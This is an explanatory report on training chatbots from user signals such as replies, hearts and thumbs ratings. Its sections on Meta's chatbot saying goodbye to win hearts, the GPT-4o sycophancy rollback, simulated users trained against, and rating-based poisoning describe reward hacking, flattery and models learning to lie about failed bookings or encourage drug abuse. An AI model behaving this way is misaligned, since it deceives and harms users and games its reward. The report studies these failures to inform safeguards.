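*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers trained on 3.1 million responses from BlenderBot's public website, with a separate classifier for each of several implicit signals. For each test conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate responses and a classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen response with the one BlenderBot would ordinarily give, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each response was controversial or unfriendly.

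| Signal used for ranking | Crowdworkers preferred the reranked response | Crowdworkers preferred the ordinary response | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary response) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | 32.0% | 33.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply had at least 20 words | 43.0% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply had at least 5 words | 36.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
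| Reply was positive or neutral, with at least 5 words | 37.5% | 29.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Reply was positive, with at least 5 words | 38.0% | 31.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Reply was joyful, with at least 5 words | 36.5% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Ranking by the predicted chance of a reply was the worst choice. It made responses more controversial and more unfriendly, and crowdworkers liked them no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that provocative responses are likely to get replies. Reranking also had little room to raise the classifier's scores, because ordinary responses already averaged 0.957, meaning that nearly all of them were predicted to get a reply. Reranking raised the average to 0.999.

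Ranking responses to elicit long replies from users produced the largest lead with crowdworkers but also more unfriendly responses, since a long reply can be a tirade. Joyful replies were the safest signal tested, with a significant lead and half as many controversial responses. But ranking for joy may make a chatbot avoid serious subjects, since people seldom react with joy to a conversation about injustice or a bad day.

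The percentages appear to come from about 200 responses per signal. The rise in unfriendliness from 9.0% to 12.5% would then be seven more responses, which could be chance, while the halving of controversial responses is less likely to be. Nearly every signal also made the chatbot ask for information more often, and some of the extra questions were off-topic.

Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how much more the user would write in the rest of the conversation. The classifiers were right less than 60% of the time on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%, so the researchers dropped these signals. It may be hard to predict the rest of a conversation from one response, at least with this amount of data.

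The results cast some doubt on whether Chai's longer conversations were better ones, because Chai's continuation label is almost the same signal as "user replied". Role-play users may want different things from BlenderBot's users, so Chai's reward model did not necessarily choose provocative responses. But an absorbing story and an argument can both keep a user replying, and conversation length doesn't show which one happened.

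### Cost, delay and control

Best-of-N multiplies the compute needed to generate responses by N. It can also make users wait, because the reward model scores finished responses, so the system can't display a response while generating it. Irvine and colleagues found that, compared with four candidates, eight lengthened conversations by 6.9% and sixteen by 13.6%. When they deliberately delayed responses, a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3.0% and a two-second delay by 6.1%. A two-second delay would therefore cancel most of the benefit of going from four candidates to eight, and the researchers kept N at 4.

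Developers have published few recent accounts of reranking every response with a model trained on user signals. CHAI's *Applied Research* page lists reward models and rejection sampling among the company's methods, without details. It also lists routing, a related method that takes less compute than reranking, in which the system chooses a model before generating a response.

In 2025, ChatGPT gained a router of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, it chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and learned continuously from signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred responses, and measured correctness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, and gave them the fast model by default. Routing avoids generating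 several responses, but the system has to predict which model will do better without seeing either response.

The main advantage of reranking is control. A developer can replace a faulty reward model the same day, use different ones for different products, and inspect the rejected responses. The developer loses some of this control by later training the chatbot on conversation logs, because the logs contain the responses the reward model selected. The chatbot then learns the reward model's preferences and keeps them even after the developer turns reranking off.

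Reranking alone does not train the chatbot, so the developer has to generate N candidate responses on every turn to keep the benefit. For Meta AI, Han and colleagues used best-of-4 during training instead, so the finished chatbot needs to generate only one response per turn.

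## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the scores?

A chatbot trained on the scores learns to write high-scoring responses, but the training also changes how it behaves in conversations that nobody checked. In Meta's main experiment, users gave the chatbot up to 28% more hearts, but it scored lower for helpfulness and sometimes said goodbye to people who had just greeted it.

### How a score changes the policy

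For each prompt, the policy writes several candidate responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm adjusts the policy to make the higher-scoring candidates more likely, then repeats the process with the adjusted policy. Algorithms differ in how much of the information in the scores they use.

The simplest method trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring candidate. *RAFT* (2023), which presents a method of this kind, points out that the method uses only the ranking of the candidates, while PPO, an algorithm common in early RLHF systems, also depends on the size of the scores. If a faulty reward model scores one response 50 and the others 1, PPO may make a much larger update than it would for a score of 2, while imitation makes the same update in both cases.

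Online DPO uses two of the candidates, treating the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(ratio for chosen) − log(ratio for rejected)])

Each ratio is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. If training has made the chosen response 1.5 times as likely as before and the rejected response half as likely, the logarithms of the ratios are 0.41 and −0.69, and their difference is 1.10. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.64, compared with 0.69 before training.

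GRPO learns from all the candidates by comparing each score with the group's average. Nie and colleagues compared GRPO with online DPO in an A/B test, using the same starting model and data. People used the GRPO version 1.52% more regularly, perhaps because GRPO learns from every candidate.

### Hearts as one of three rewards

Han and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained it with three reward models. P[Love] predicted hearts, and the other two were trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the model generated four responses and the update favoured the best one, with a KL penalty. Training took about 10,000 steps, or one to two days on 256 specialised processors.

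Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The safety model, for example, scored responses to hostile requests, while P[Love] scored responses to ordinary messages from Meta AI's users. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love], with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
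| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in rate of hearts in A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The A/B test covered at least a million prompts per version. At the usual rate, a million responses receive about 1,000 hearts, so the gains amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts. The 95% intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is greater. The smaller gain could be due to chance, but the larger one is very unlikely to be.

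P[Love]'s average score rose by 18% and 33%, slightly more than the rate of hearts did, but within the margins of error. The score therefore still predicted hearts reasonably well after the policy had trained on it, and the problems appeared in qualities that hearts don't measure.

Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between such scores are meaningful, not percentages. If the version with a weight of 0.3 scored 0.25 lower on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the version without P[Love] about 56% of the time. The same calculation gives 52% for the weight of 0.1. These losses are modest, but they are estimated from a reward model's scores, not from new human comparisons.

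Safety violations rose by about 1.3 percentage points in both versions, and tripling the weight did not raise them further. The researchers give no margin of error for these figures. They write in their summary that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is more favourable than their results.

The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Training on hearts seems to have changed the chatbot's personality much more than its competence.

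### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The "bye" habit began because users tend to give a heart as they close a conversation. In P[Love]'s training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot may say goodbye because the user is leaving, and the user may give a heart because they enjoyed the conversation, not because of the goodbye. P[Love] still learned to give warm farewells high scores.

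During training, a candidate that ended with a farewell could therefore score higher than three that didn't, and the update would then make farewells more likely. Because each reward model had its own prompts, the helpfulness model didn't score these candidates. Only the KL penalty and the policy's training on the other prompts counteracted this.

P[Love] takes the earlier conversation as input, so it could have learned that a farewell belongs only at the end, but it didn't learn this well enough. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the chatbot, and a high-scoring response says that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish, and the version with a weight of 0.3 says goodbye several times in a row. Han and colleagues saw these misplaced farewells mostly when a prompt was unclear.

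The habit of saying goodbye probably contributed little to the gain in hearts. At a weight of 0.3, about 20,800 more responses per million contained "bye". If each was twice as likely as an average response to receive a heart, the habit accounts for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. This estimate may be too high, since a goodbye in the middle of a conversation probably pleases users less than one at the end.

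Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3, because the version trained with a weight of 0.1 didn't repeat its goodbyes. But that version already showed 62% of the rise in "bye" seen at 0.3, with only 35% of the gain in hearts. Both versions also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question. Some of those questions were filler, such as "How can I help you further?", so losing them isn't always bad. In the grinder chat, though, a chatbot with this tendency might send the return label and wish the customer a lovely day without asking whether they wanted a replacement.

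The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this problem because it measured hearts per response, and a conversation that ends early produces fewer responses without lowering that rate. The researchers suggest that the habit could harm long-term engagement, but they report neither conversation length nor retention. Training had the same limitation, since it rewarded one response at a time. A conversation-level rating could penalise a chatbot for ending a conversation too soon, although a warm ending may also raise that rating.

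### Version 12 of Meta's social chatbots

Over-optimisation also happens when the main reward comes from paid annotators. Meta's social chatbots were trained this way, and version 12 got worse while its scores improved.

Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of prompts for which the reward model preferred the new version's response to the old version's. They calculated it separately for prompts from user traffic and from internal traffic, where staff and contractors talked to the characters. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%.

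| Measure | Version 11 | Version 12 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How regularly people used the chatbot | +4.47% | +0.05% | +8.8% |
| How much active users engaged | +18.2% | −2.9% | +11.2% |

Version 12's win rate reached 70.7% on user traffic but fell to 43.7% on internal traffic. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had moved towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, so its scores for them were unreliable. Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, but this can't fully explain version 12's failure, because version 11 was one of the most successful releases.

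The user-signal models apparently gave no warning, as their scores for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. A second reward model is a useful check only if its errors differ from those of the first.

The team then decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%, though elsewhere in the paper they give the limit as 70%. The 65% limit is cautious because it allows less improvement per release than best-of-2 alone, which would win about 67% of comparisons. Small changes can still accumulate from one release to the next.

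Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement grew again. The team also changed the annotation guidelines and the training data after version 12, so the recovery doesn't show how much the limit helped. A limit can't show what kind of change produced a win rate, since a chatbot could reach 60% by using more emojis or by giving better answers.

Optimising for engagement may have made the model worse at mathematics and programming. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for Llama 3 70B. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, Version 7 scored 66.6% and Llama 3 70B scored 86.0%. The versions had different training data as well as different rewards, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

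### Gains from user feedback in the laboratory

*WildReward*, which trained its reward model on users' follow-up messages, found more encouraging results on standard benchmarks. It used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 20,000 prompts, about 60% of them subjective tasks and the rest mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

They generated the candidates in two ways. In the offline version, the original model wrote four responses to each prompt before training began. In the online version, the current policy wrote eight new responses to each prompt during training. Both versions paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The table compares both versions with online training that used scores from ArmoRM, an older reward model.

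| Training | GSM8K (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 78.7 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Offline, WildReward's scores | 84.3 | 80.9 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Online, ArmoRM's scores | 86.7 | 80.6 | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Online, WildReward's scores | 87.9 | 82.1 | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

Online training raised the average by 4.5 points and offline training by 0.5. The researchers suggest that offline examples become outdated as the policy changes, so the policy is still being trained to avoid mistakes it no longer makes. This is plausible, but the online version also had twice as many candidates, which widens the gap between the best and the worst.

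The biggest gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, where GPT-4o-mini compared responses. The improvement in mathematics is harder to attribute to a judge's preferences, since those answers are right or wrong. The benchmarks can't show whether users were more satisfied, or whether the model had picked up a habit like the goodbyes from Meta's model. The researchers didn't use full reinforcement learning because of its cost and instability.

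Besides rewriting responses that users had complained about, Jin and colleagues developed a method for requests that drew no complaint, in which the reward takes account of the individual user's preferences. A language model summarised each WildChat user's preferences from earlier messages, such as a liking for statistics. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 responses to each request, and an existing reward model scored them using the summary. The researchers then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses for online DPO.

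The researchers tested the results on held-out conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared each new response with ChatGPT's original one, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the new response won.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Fits the user's preferences | Follows instructions | Better overall for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Scores without the user summary | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
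| Scores with the user summary | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites made with the complaint | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |

Training with the summary raised the overall win rate by 18.8 points, compared with 15.4 points without it. Most of the gain therefore came from an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs, not user ratings. Complaints made a somewhat larger difference than the 3.4 points added by the summary, since rewrites that used them led to a win rate 5.7 points higher than rewrites that didn't.

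The judge used the same kind of summary as was used in training, which may exaggerate the gain in fitting users' preferences. A small human study supports the overall improvement. Ten people each compared 50 responses. They preferred the model trained with rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, and the model trained with scores and the summary 74.0% of the time. But they were judging other people's conversations, so this doesn't show that the original users would have agreed.

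Jin and colleagues also trained on simulated complaints about mathematical solutions, which pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users found the errors using human annotations, so their complaints were much more reliable than those of most real users.

### What happens after weeks of training

These laboratory studies trained a model once on a fixed set of prompts. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) instead followed small language models that trained every night on their own work from that day. It covered 127 runs lasting up to a year, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and only simulated users.

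In most runs, the smaller model worked as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It attempted 30 requests a day, and the user reacted to each result. A judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and the model trained on the successful ones overnight. The judge gave one verdict for each attempt of up to 15 steps, much as a user might give one rating for a whole conversation.

Kongsilp compared several judges. One knew the true outcome, and in other runs the model judged its own work. Another judge was a fixed rule that was given the type of reaction the simulated user had chosen, so it never misread one. The rest were versions of a separate small model that read the user's reaction and didn't change during the run. They interpreted reactions that had already happened, whereas P[Love] predicts reactions in advance. The table gives average scores out of 100 on held-out requests,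 where models started at about 13.

| Who decided what the model learned from | Day 14 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself | 27.0 | Not run |
| The model itself, told the user's reaction | 23.1 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| Fixed rule that never misread a reaction | 41.6 | Not run |
| Reaction reader 1, with plain-spoken users | 39.7 | Not run |
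| Reaction reader 2, with more realistic users | 22.5 | Not run |
| Reaction reader 3, with more realistic users | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |
| No training | 14.2 | Not run |

Models that judged themselves improved quickly at first, averaging 55 on day 7, but then lost most of the gain. Reader 2 failed because it treated politeness as approval. It gave full marks to one attempt in which the assistant had bought nothing and the shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" Three of its five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

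Kongsilp then built reader 3, which first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it classified only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for reader 2. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2–10% of the attempts they trained on were failures. Because clear approval was rare, they trained on about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge was given the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two attempts a day would test this.

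Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures in their training data tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reaction reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never trained on anything.

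A second experiment used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The reader judged the whole conversation from the customer's closing message. Customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often sincerely thanked an assistant that had made the wrong booking change or none at all. About 80% of the conversations the reader accepted had failed. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

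The model's success rate also fell, from 23% to 13%, when it was trained with a judge that was given the true outcome. About three quarters of those successful examples concerned airlines, and the model got better at airline tasks while getting worse at others. There were only three runs per judge, and the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the model succeeded 35% of the time after training on true outcomes and 2% of the time after training on customers' reactions.

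Three mistaken labels wouldn't make a large chatbot trained on a million reactions collapse. The WebShop models also learned little except to complete a purchase. They did so in 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of training with the true outcome. But mistakes that users can't see are a problem for models of any size. If the grinder's owner had never seen the 30-day limit on the website, they might have thanked the chatbot for the wrong answer, and even a perfect reading of their message wouldn't have revealed the error.

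### Safeguards against reward hacking

The simplest safeguard is to give the user-signal model a small weight. Han and colleagues recommend trying several weights and choosing one that limits the side effects. In their experiment, a smaller weight reduced the loss of helpfulness and the gain in hearts by roughly the same proportion. It did less to prevent the goodbyes, and follow-up questions fell by about half at either weight. A developer who looks only for obvious faults such as repeated goodbyes may therefore choose too high a weight.

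Adding separate rewards can protect qualities that users don't reward. The safety reward may explain why violations didn't increase further when the weight on P[Love] tripled, but Han and colleagues didn't train a version without that reward. Using a separate set of prompts for each reward weakens this protection, because a response to an ordinary message can score well on P[Love] without being checked for helpfulness.

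Han and colleagues propose a constraint that would close this gap, though they haven't tested it. The policy would learn from a response with a high P[Love] score only if its helpfulness score was also high. Suppose a user says hello and the policy writes these four candidates:

| Candidate | P[Love] score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the user and asks what they need | 0.02 | 1.6 |
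| Greets the user warmly and offers some ideas | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Greets the user and says goodbye | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Says only "Hi" | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Ranking by P[Love] alone would select the goodbye. If the developer first discards the two candidates with the lowest helpfulness scores, the warm greeting ranks highest. When a user is really leaving, a farewell should get a high helpfulness score and pass this filter. Comparing candidates for the same prompt also avoids a fixed threshold, which would be unreliable because helpfulness scores aren't comparable between prompts. The filter would fail wherever the helpfulness model makes the same mistake as P[Love].

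Fresh data has the best evidence from live use of any safeguard, although that evidence is about engagement, not reward hacking. In the A/B test described earlier, people engaged more with Meta's social chatbot when it had trained on recent prompts. *WildReward*'s results suggest that fresh responses help too. Neither corrects a flaw in the reward model, and a policy that keeps generating new responses has more chances to find one. Fixing the flaw requires labelling responses from the current policy.

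Nie and colleagues also used more specific measures. After the chatbot began to repeat itself endlessly, they penalised long responses and made several other changes, which reduced these loops by 57.8%. They wrote a program to remove stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from the training data, and repetitive phrases became 60% less common. These measures work well, but only for problems that someone has already noticed.

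Some developers have decided not to optimise user signals directly. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes notifications about videos, where celebrities' names and specific numbers attract clicks. The team explored reinforcement learning and DPO but concluded that training on clicks could teach the model to invent such details. They kept supervised fine-tuning and applied the user signal only through a reward model that chose between finished notifications. In an A/B test, clicks rose by 14% on the notifications that the system replaced.

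## Does training on user approval produce flattery or manipulation?

Training on user approval can produce both. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered users. In simulations, models trained on user approval have learned to lie to users and encourage drug abuse. It is less clear how much of the flattery in ordinary chatbots comes from such training, because language models pick up some of it earlier in training.

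### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined changes involving fresher data, ChatGPT's memory of its users and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

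OpenAI gave no weights for these rewards, but a simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the primary reward and the thumbs reward, and the thumbs reward is 0.3 higher for a flattering response than for an honest one. If the primary reward is 0.4 higher for the honest response, the flattering one gets the higher total only when the thumbs reward has more than 57% of the weight. If the primary reward is just 0.05 higher for the honest response, a little over 14% is enough. A new reward can therefore change behaviour most on requests where the old reward was nearly the same for both responses, such as a question about whether a business idea is any good.

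Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly made it part of the experts' testing. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

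*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to this version daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked, a firmer conclusion than OpenAI published.

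Users complained as soon as OpenAI released the update. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. That version, from March, was apparently sycophantic too, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the flattery in March. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, so user feedback may still have contributed to the March version's flattery.

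OpenAI promised to let problems of behaviour and personality block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

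### Manipulation of simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported more serious harm in simulation. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative feedback on its responses, in conversations of one or two turns with other language models playing the users. Their training method, KTO, learns directly from unpaired labels like these, so there was no separate reward model that could mispredict what the users liked. After each round, the researchers collected new feedback on the updated model and trained it again.

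| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug abuse |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Advice that led them to go ahead, because they then had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
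| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had been through safety training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. The results show that further training can override the effects of safety training. They don't show that typical users would cause this, because the researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour.

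A second experiment made the therapy setting more realistic by giving most users better judgement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If each user approves only of the kind of response they favour, giving everyone good advice earns 98% approval, while a model that can tell the groups apart can reach 100%. A developer who watched only average approval would see it rise by two percentage points and might mistake this for an ordinary improvement. Paid annotators are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its response.

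The researchers tried two main safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to recognise this subtler harm.

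Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they call their advice setting unrealistic. When they tried optimising over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They expect better methods for long conversations to make manipulation more effective, but they haven't shown this.

### What real users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence from real users. It sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude and used a language model to flag those that might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion or write a break-up message for the user to send unchanged. The study treats each thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a rating of the whole conversation.

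The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings were well below average when the text showed that users had gone against their own values by acting on Claude's advice, and these users often said they regretted it. Ratings were still above average when users had come to believe something false, probably because they hadn't noticed. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful response, so they may have liked these conversations for other reasons.

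The same study tested a standard preference model, trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more candidates didn't change the share of disempowering responses much, so the preference model neither reproduced the tilt in users' ratings nor counteracted it.

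### How much flattery comes from preference training?

A preference for agreement isn't necessarily a preference for flattery, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge how far each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The table shows the results for three public preference datasets. Each gap is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating, minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

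| Data set | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for validation was weak overall, and it was often strongest when the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble ordinary chatbot users, the preference was much stronger when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

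Even a weak preference can matter if training pushes hard enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. With the usual KL penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief by

exp(d / β)

Here *d* is how much higher the reward model scores endorsing the belief than correcting it, assuming all responses of each type get the same score. If people prefer the endorsement 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a *d* of about 0.2. With β = 0.1, the odds of endorsement rise 7.4-fold, so a model that endorsed the belief 10% of the time would end up endorsing it 45% of the time.

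Measurements of actual models show smaller changes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open model families after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of earlier training data are more to blame.

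This is good evidence against treating preference training as the main source of sycophancy in those models. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the study didn't test a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users. Fine-tuning may also pass on habits from older chatbots that learned from preferences. OpenAI, for example, fine-tunes on responses written partly by existing models.

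In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that two kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. All the base models they tested already shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models largely did not drop a correct answer because the user objected, but every model with further training showed this behaviour, including those whose only further training was supervised fine-tuning.

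Yang and colleagues found the opposite for objections, with base models giving in to them more often than their fine-tuned versions did. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, with reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a plain objection with no reason or alternative answer.

Flattery can also increase without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

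### Planting falsehoods through ratings

Some users may rate responses dishonestly. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single user with no special access could choose ratings that made a model repeat falsehoods to all its users. The researchers planted facts about imaginary animals, false financial news and insecure programming habits in small language models. The models' general ability hardly changed, so a standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

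In the imaginary-animals experiment, malicious examples made up 10% of a training set of 2,000, a far larger share than one person could supply to a popular chatbot. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, so a large user base may offer less protection than developers assume. They trained the models directly on the ratings, so their results don't show how much of a falsehood would pass through a separate reward model. Limiting how many ratings one account can contribute is an obvious precaution.

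### Why approval can mislead, and what would help

Training on sincere user ratings can cause harm, and this has three main explanations. Users may like flattery, the reward model may predict their preferences inaccurately, or users may rate a response before they know its consequences. A developer could tell these apart by showing users a flattering and an honest response, asking which they prefer, and asking again once they know the outcome.

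| Explanation | Preferred at first | Preferred after the outcome | Scored higher by the reward model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users like flattery | Flattering | Flattering | Flattering | Add other rewards |
| The reward model misreads users | Honest | Honest | Flattering | Build a better reward model |
| Ratings come too early | Flattering | Honest | Flattering | Collect ratings later, or measure outcomes |

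If users like flattery, predicting their approval more accurately won't reduce it. The Chatbot Arena votes support the idea that users like flattery, and so does the reaction to GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. The remedy is to also reward something else, such as accuracy, heavily enough to outweigh approval. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, safety data helped little, perhaps because it came from different conversations than the ones users rewarded.

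Meta's "bye" habit arose because the reward model misinterpreted hearts that users gave because they were leaving happy. A language model used as a judge can make similar mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges instructed to emphasise qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained using judges instructed to play those qualities down. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this, however, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

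Clearer instructions can reduce such errors. Kongsilp told the last reaction reader to treat thanks for effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence as unclear rather than as approval. But misreading can't fully explain GPT-4o's flattery, since real users in the A/B test liked the model.

The third explanation fits cases where a user can't yet check what the chatbot said. In the grinder chat, a false promise of a courier might have earned a thumbs-up, and the customer would have learned it was false only when nobody came. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy in a simulated shop. A language model played a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot could see every product's details. The customer compared two whole conversations, either right after deciding what to buy or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

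The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B on each kind of comparison, then tested both with 200 people. True utility is −1 for a purchase that fails the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

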